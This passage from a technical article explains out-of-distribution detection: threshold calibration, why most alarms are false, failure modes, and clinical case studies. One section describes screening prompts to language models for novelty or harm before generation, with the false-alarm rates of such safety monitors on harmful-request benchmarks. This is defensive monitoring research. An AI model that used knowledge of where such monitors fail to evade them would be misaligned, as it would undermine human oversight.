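Measured errors are smaller but still serious. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds meant to flag 10% of ID inputs, in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The detectors flagged 19.4%, compared with 10.0% when thresholds were set on held-out ID data. Balachandran attributes the difference to drift between training and test data, though a covariance overfitted to the training data would have a similar effect.

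The size of the held-out set also matters. If the threshold is the $l$-th highest of $v$ held-out scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $l$ and $v+1-l$, which *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* uses to guarantee a maximum rate. For a target of 5%, the distribution gives these limits:

| Held-out ID texts | Threshold | True false-alarm rate, upper limit with 95% confidence |
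|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th highest score | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest score | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500th highest score | 5.4% |

Developers with 1,000 held-out texts who want to be 95% sure of flagging less than 5% of familiar inputs should set the threshold at the 39th highest score instead of the 50th. These limits hold only while the familiar inputs remain similar to the held-out ones. They also don't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes the same gap after deriving a similar bound on how often a detector flags safe prompts.

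### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10,000 texts arrive, of which 50 come from a new source and 50 belong to a new class. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, whichever score the developers use. The average miss rates that Chen and colleagues measured then give the following:

| Score | New-source texts caught | New-class texts caught | Total caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
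|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNOME, the averaged score | 32 | 32 | 64 | 495 | 11% |
| Generic features | 35 | 15 | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Tuned features | 10 | 33 | 43 | 495 | 8% |

Averaging finds 14 more OOD texts than generic features do, but a reviewer still has to open about nine alarms to find one real case. The cause is the rarity of OOD texts. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, and the detector catches a share $t$ of them and flags a share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

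$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

At $\pi=0.01$, half of the alarms are real only if $t$ is 99 times $\alpha$. If 10% of the texts were OOD instead of 1%, 59% of the alarms from the same averaged score and threshold would be real.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also catches less. Chen and colleagues report miss rates only for the 95% threshold, so the other rows here are estimates for GNOME from the normal model used earlier for averaging:

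| ID texts accepted | False alarms | OOD texts caught, of 100 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 76 | 7% |
| 95% | 495 | 64 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 37 | 27% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 14 | 58% |

Moving the threshold from 99% to 95% finds 27 more OOD texts and adds 396 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra text found. This is worthwhile if missing an OOD text is worse than making 15 needless checks. Moving from 95% to 90% adds about 40 false alarms for each extra text found. Developers should redo the table with their own scores.

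A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. When training and test video came from the same dataset, catching 90% of the anomalous frames produced a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

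### What to record

The two standardised distances show which kind of novelty triggered an alarm, as they did for the tweet and the plot summary earlier. A useful log entry contains both distances, the text's length, the classifier's label, and the versions of the network and the threshold.

If only the generic distance is high, developers can label a sample from the apparent new source and check whether the classifier still works on it. If only the tuned distance is high, someone has to read the text, because a familiar text that is hard to classify can look like one from a new class. If both distances are high, the input was probably meant for another system.

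Reviewing the alarms does not reveal what the detector missed. In the base-rate example, the 95% threshold lets through 36 OOD texts among more than 9,400 accepted ones, so a reviewer reading accepted texts at random would find about one OOD text in every 260. It takes less work to insert known OOD texts from the test pairs into the stream at intervals, keep them from reaching users, and count how many the detector flags.

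*TRIAGE*, which covers the evaluation of clinical AI, calls the silent run in step 4 "shadow mode". The system makes predictions but clinicians do not see them, so developers can measure drift without affecting patient care.

### How detectors go wrong

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples to estimate a covariance | New familiar inputs score far above the training inputs; rankings change when developers refit on another sample | Shrink the covariance or use nearest neighbours |
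| Outliers in the training data | The threshold jumps between neighbouring percentiles; the most distant training inputs do not belong | Remove the errors and refit |
| Test set separable by length alone | Length by itself has a high AUROC; detection collapses among texts of similar length | Compare texts within narrow length ranges |
| Re-tuned model scored with old statistics | The alarm rate changes on the day of the release, and only the tuned distance moves | Recompute the means, covariance, standardisation and threshold |
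| Good average hides one missed shift | One test pair is far worse than the rest | Set a minimum for each expected shift |

*Too few examples.* *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) shows the first failure on ROSTD, with five examples for each intent. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly when the covariance came from only 60 texts. With 768 features, a covariance from so few texts has no inverse. Shrinkage mixes in a multiple of the identity matrix:

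$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I .$$

The fraction is the average variance of the features. If this average is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a direction in which the training texts never vary gets a variance of 0.1 instead of 0. Choosing $\alpha$ requires no OOD data. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses a formula by Ledoit and Wolf to compute $\alpha$ from the training features.

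*Outliers.* A few odd training images can raise a gate's threshold, as in the example with photographs of rocks. Outliers also distort a covariance. Suppose that 1,000 training texts have a variance of 1 in some direction, and one corrupted file lies 50 standard deviations from the mean. The file adds about 2,500/1,000 = 2.5 to the variance, which rises to about 3.5. A new text that was 5 standard deviations from the mean is now only about 2.7 standard deviations away.

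A detector can separate Chen and colleagues' short film reviews from their long ones by length alone. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), which tests scores from the internal states of language models, finds that strong separation is lost when only texts in shared length ranges are compared. A detector in use may have this problem if nearly all the texts it flags are unusually long or short.

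When the task-specific network is fine-tuned again, its features move, so the stored class means no longer mark the centres of the classes. The distance computed with the generic network is a useful control because that network has not changed. If both distances shift on the same day, the inputs have probably changed too.

If the familiar texts in the base-rate example were Wikipedia comments and the 50 new-source texts were tweets, GNOME would catch 7 of the tweets instead of 32, despite its good average.

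Results can also look good because developers fitted the detector to the kind of OOD data in the test. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), one detector missed 4.98% of the OOD images for ImageNet in the original test and 35.32% in a held-out test. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 26.20% and 79.84%. Developers should therefore leave at least one OOD dataset unused until every setting is final.

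Updating a detector from live data to keep up with changes in familiar inputs can make it misclassify those inputs as OOD. Balachandran studied detectors that store the most unusual incoming inputs as examples of OOD data. When no OOD inputs arrive, the most unusual inputs are familiar ones. Storing them makes similar inputs look more novel, so the detector stores those too. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were familiar inputs, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163.

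Comparing each candidate with a fixed set of known ID inputs before storing it breaks this loop. But Balachandran also proves that, without labels, no method can always distinguish a harmless change in familiar inputs from an influx of OOD inputs that resemble the rarest familiar ones, so someone has to label a sample before the threshold is changed.

Detectors can also fail on inputs that somebody has crafted to look familiar.

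### Screening prompts before a language model answers

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. This step, called prefill, already computes the features that a detector needs. Barkley and colleagues average the features of the prompt's tokens in a frozen Qwen3-4B model and score the result with ReSCOPED. They can then reject the prompt or send it to another system before generation starts. The check adds about 5.4 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card.

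That is well within the 50-millisecond limit that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives as typical for screening prompts in production. But the paper also notes that detectors of this kind need access to the model's internal features and have to run its prefill first. Companies that can access a model only through another firm's interface need a separate network for screening.

Barkley and colleagues also scored partial requests after each new token, with a threshold at the 99th percentile of ID scores. Scores on the first few tokens were unstable. An average over two tokens varies about twice as much as one over eight, and the detector was trained only on complete requests, so even the beginning of an ID request can score high. Repeated checks also raise the false alarm rate. Eight checks with a 1% rate each can flag up to 8% of ID requests. Developers should wait for the full prompt, or set a threshold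 for each prefix length and raise it to allow for the number of checks.

Screening for novelty is different from screening for harm. *PGuard* (2026) also uses the features of the model in use, during prefill and generation, but its classifiers score a fixed list of risks. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use novelty as a stand-in for harm. They embed about 40,000 safe prompts with three general-purpose text-embedding networks and flag inputs that do not resemble those prompts.

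The main measure is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful texts. For one version of the detector, this was 2.0% with OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, 17.3% with the harmful requests in AdvBench, 58.5% with those in HarmBench, and 87.6% with XSTest, whose questions are phrased much like ordinary ones. The pattern fits the weakness of generic features. Tweets differ from instructions to an assistant in source as well as content, so the detector may be responding more to style than to harm in OffensEval. A harmful request in ordinary wording is closer to a new class from a familiar source.

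The detector adds modestly to running time. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and checked the output every 20 tokens. This increased the running time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

### Reports from medicine and other fields

Most published tests still use stored data. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on more than 14,700 slides from public collections. The detector represents each diagnosis by an equal mixture of a text description and one example slide, which worked better than using either alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (Farzanullah, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.882 for recognising an unfamiliar radio environment in mobile networks, but only in simulation.

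Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, come closer to actual use. They studied a network that a cancer hospital had already deployed to outline the liver on CT scans, and the aim was to flag its errors. Their best detector measures how well the outlines from five copies of the network agree. They set its threshold on 400 scans and tested it on two further groups:

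| Test scans | Failures caught | Good outlines flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, almost all from the hospital's own database | 13 of 13 | about 46 of 387 (12%) | 22% |
| 100, from 69 sites in seven countries | 5 of 5 | about 22 of 95 (23%) | 19% |

The false-alarm rate nearly doubled at the other sites even with the same threshold, so each site should check the rate on its own scans. The detector caught all 18 failures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that misses 15% of failures would do the same about one time in twenty. The familiar confidence scores did much worse. The maximum softmax probability caught 7 of the 13 failures in the first group, and the energy score caught none of the 5 in the second.

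Bennett and colleagues warn that a model update may make the threshold unreliable. Resetting their threshold requires finding and labelling new failures. A threshold based only on a false-alarm rate is easier to maintain because resetting it requires only new in-distribution inputs.

Outlier detection is also used to generate alerts about individual patients' care. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tested this on past records and found that 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the stronger ones were correct. The paper cites false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for other clinical monitoring systems, a range that includes the 89% in the base-rate example. It also cites studies in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, and warns that frequent, poor alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss important ones too.
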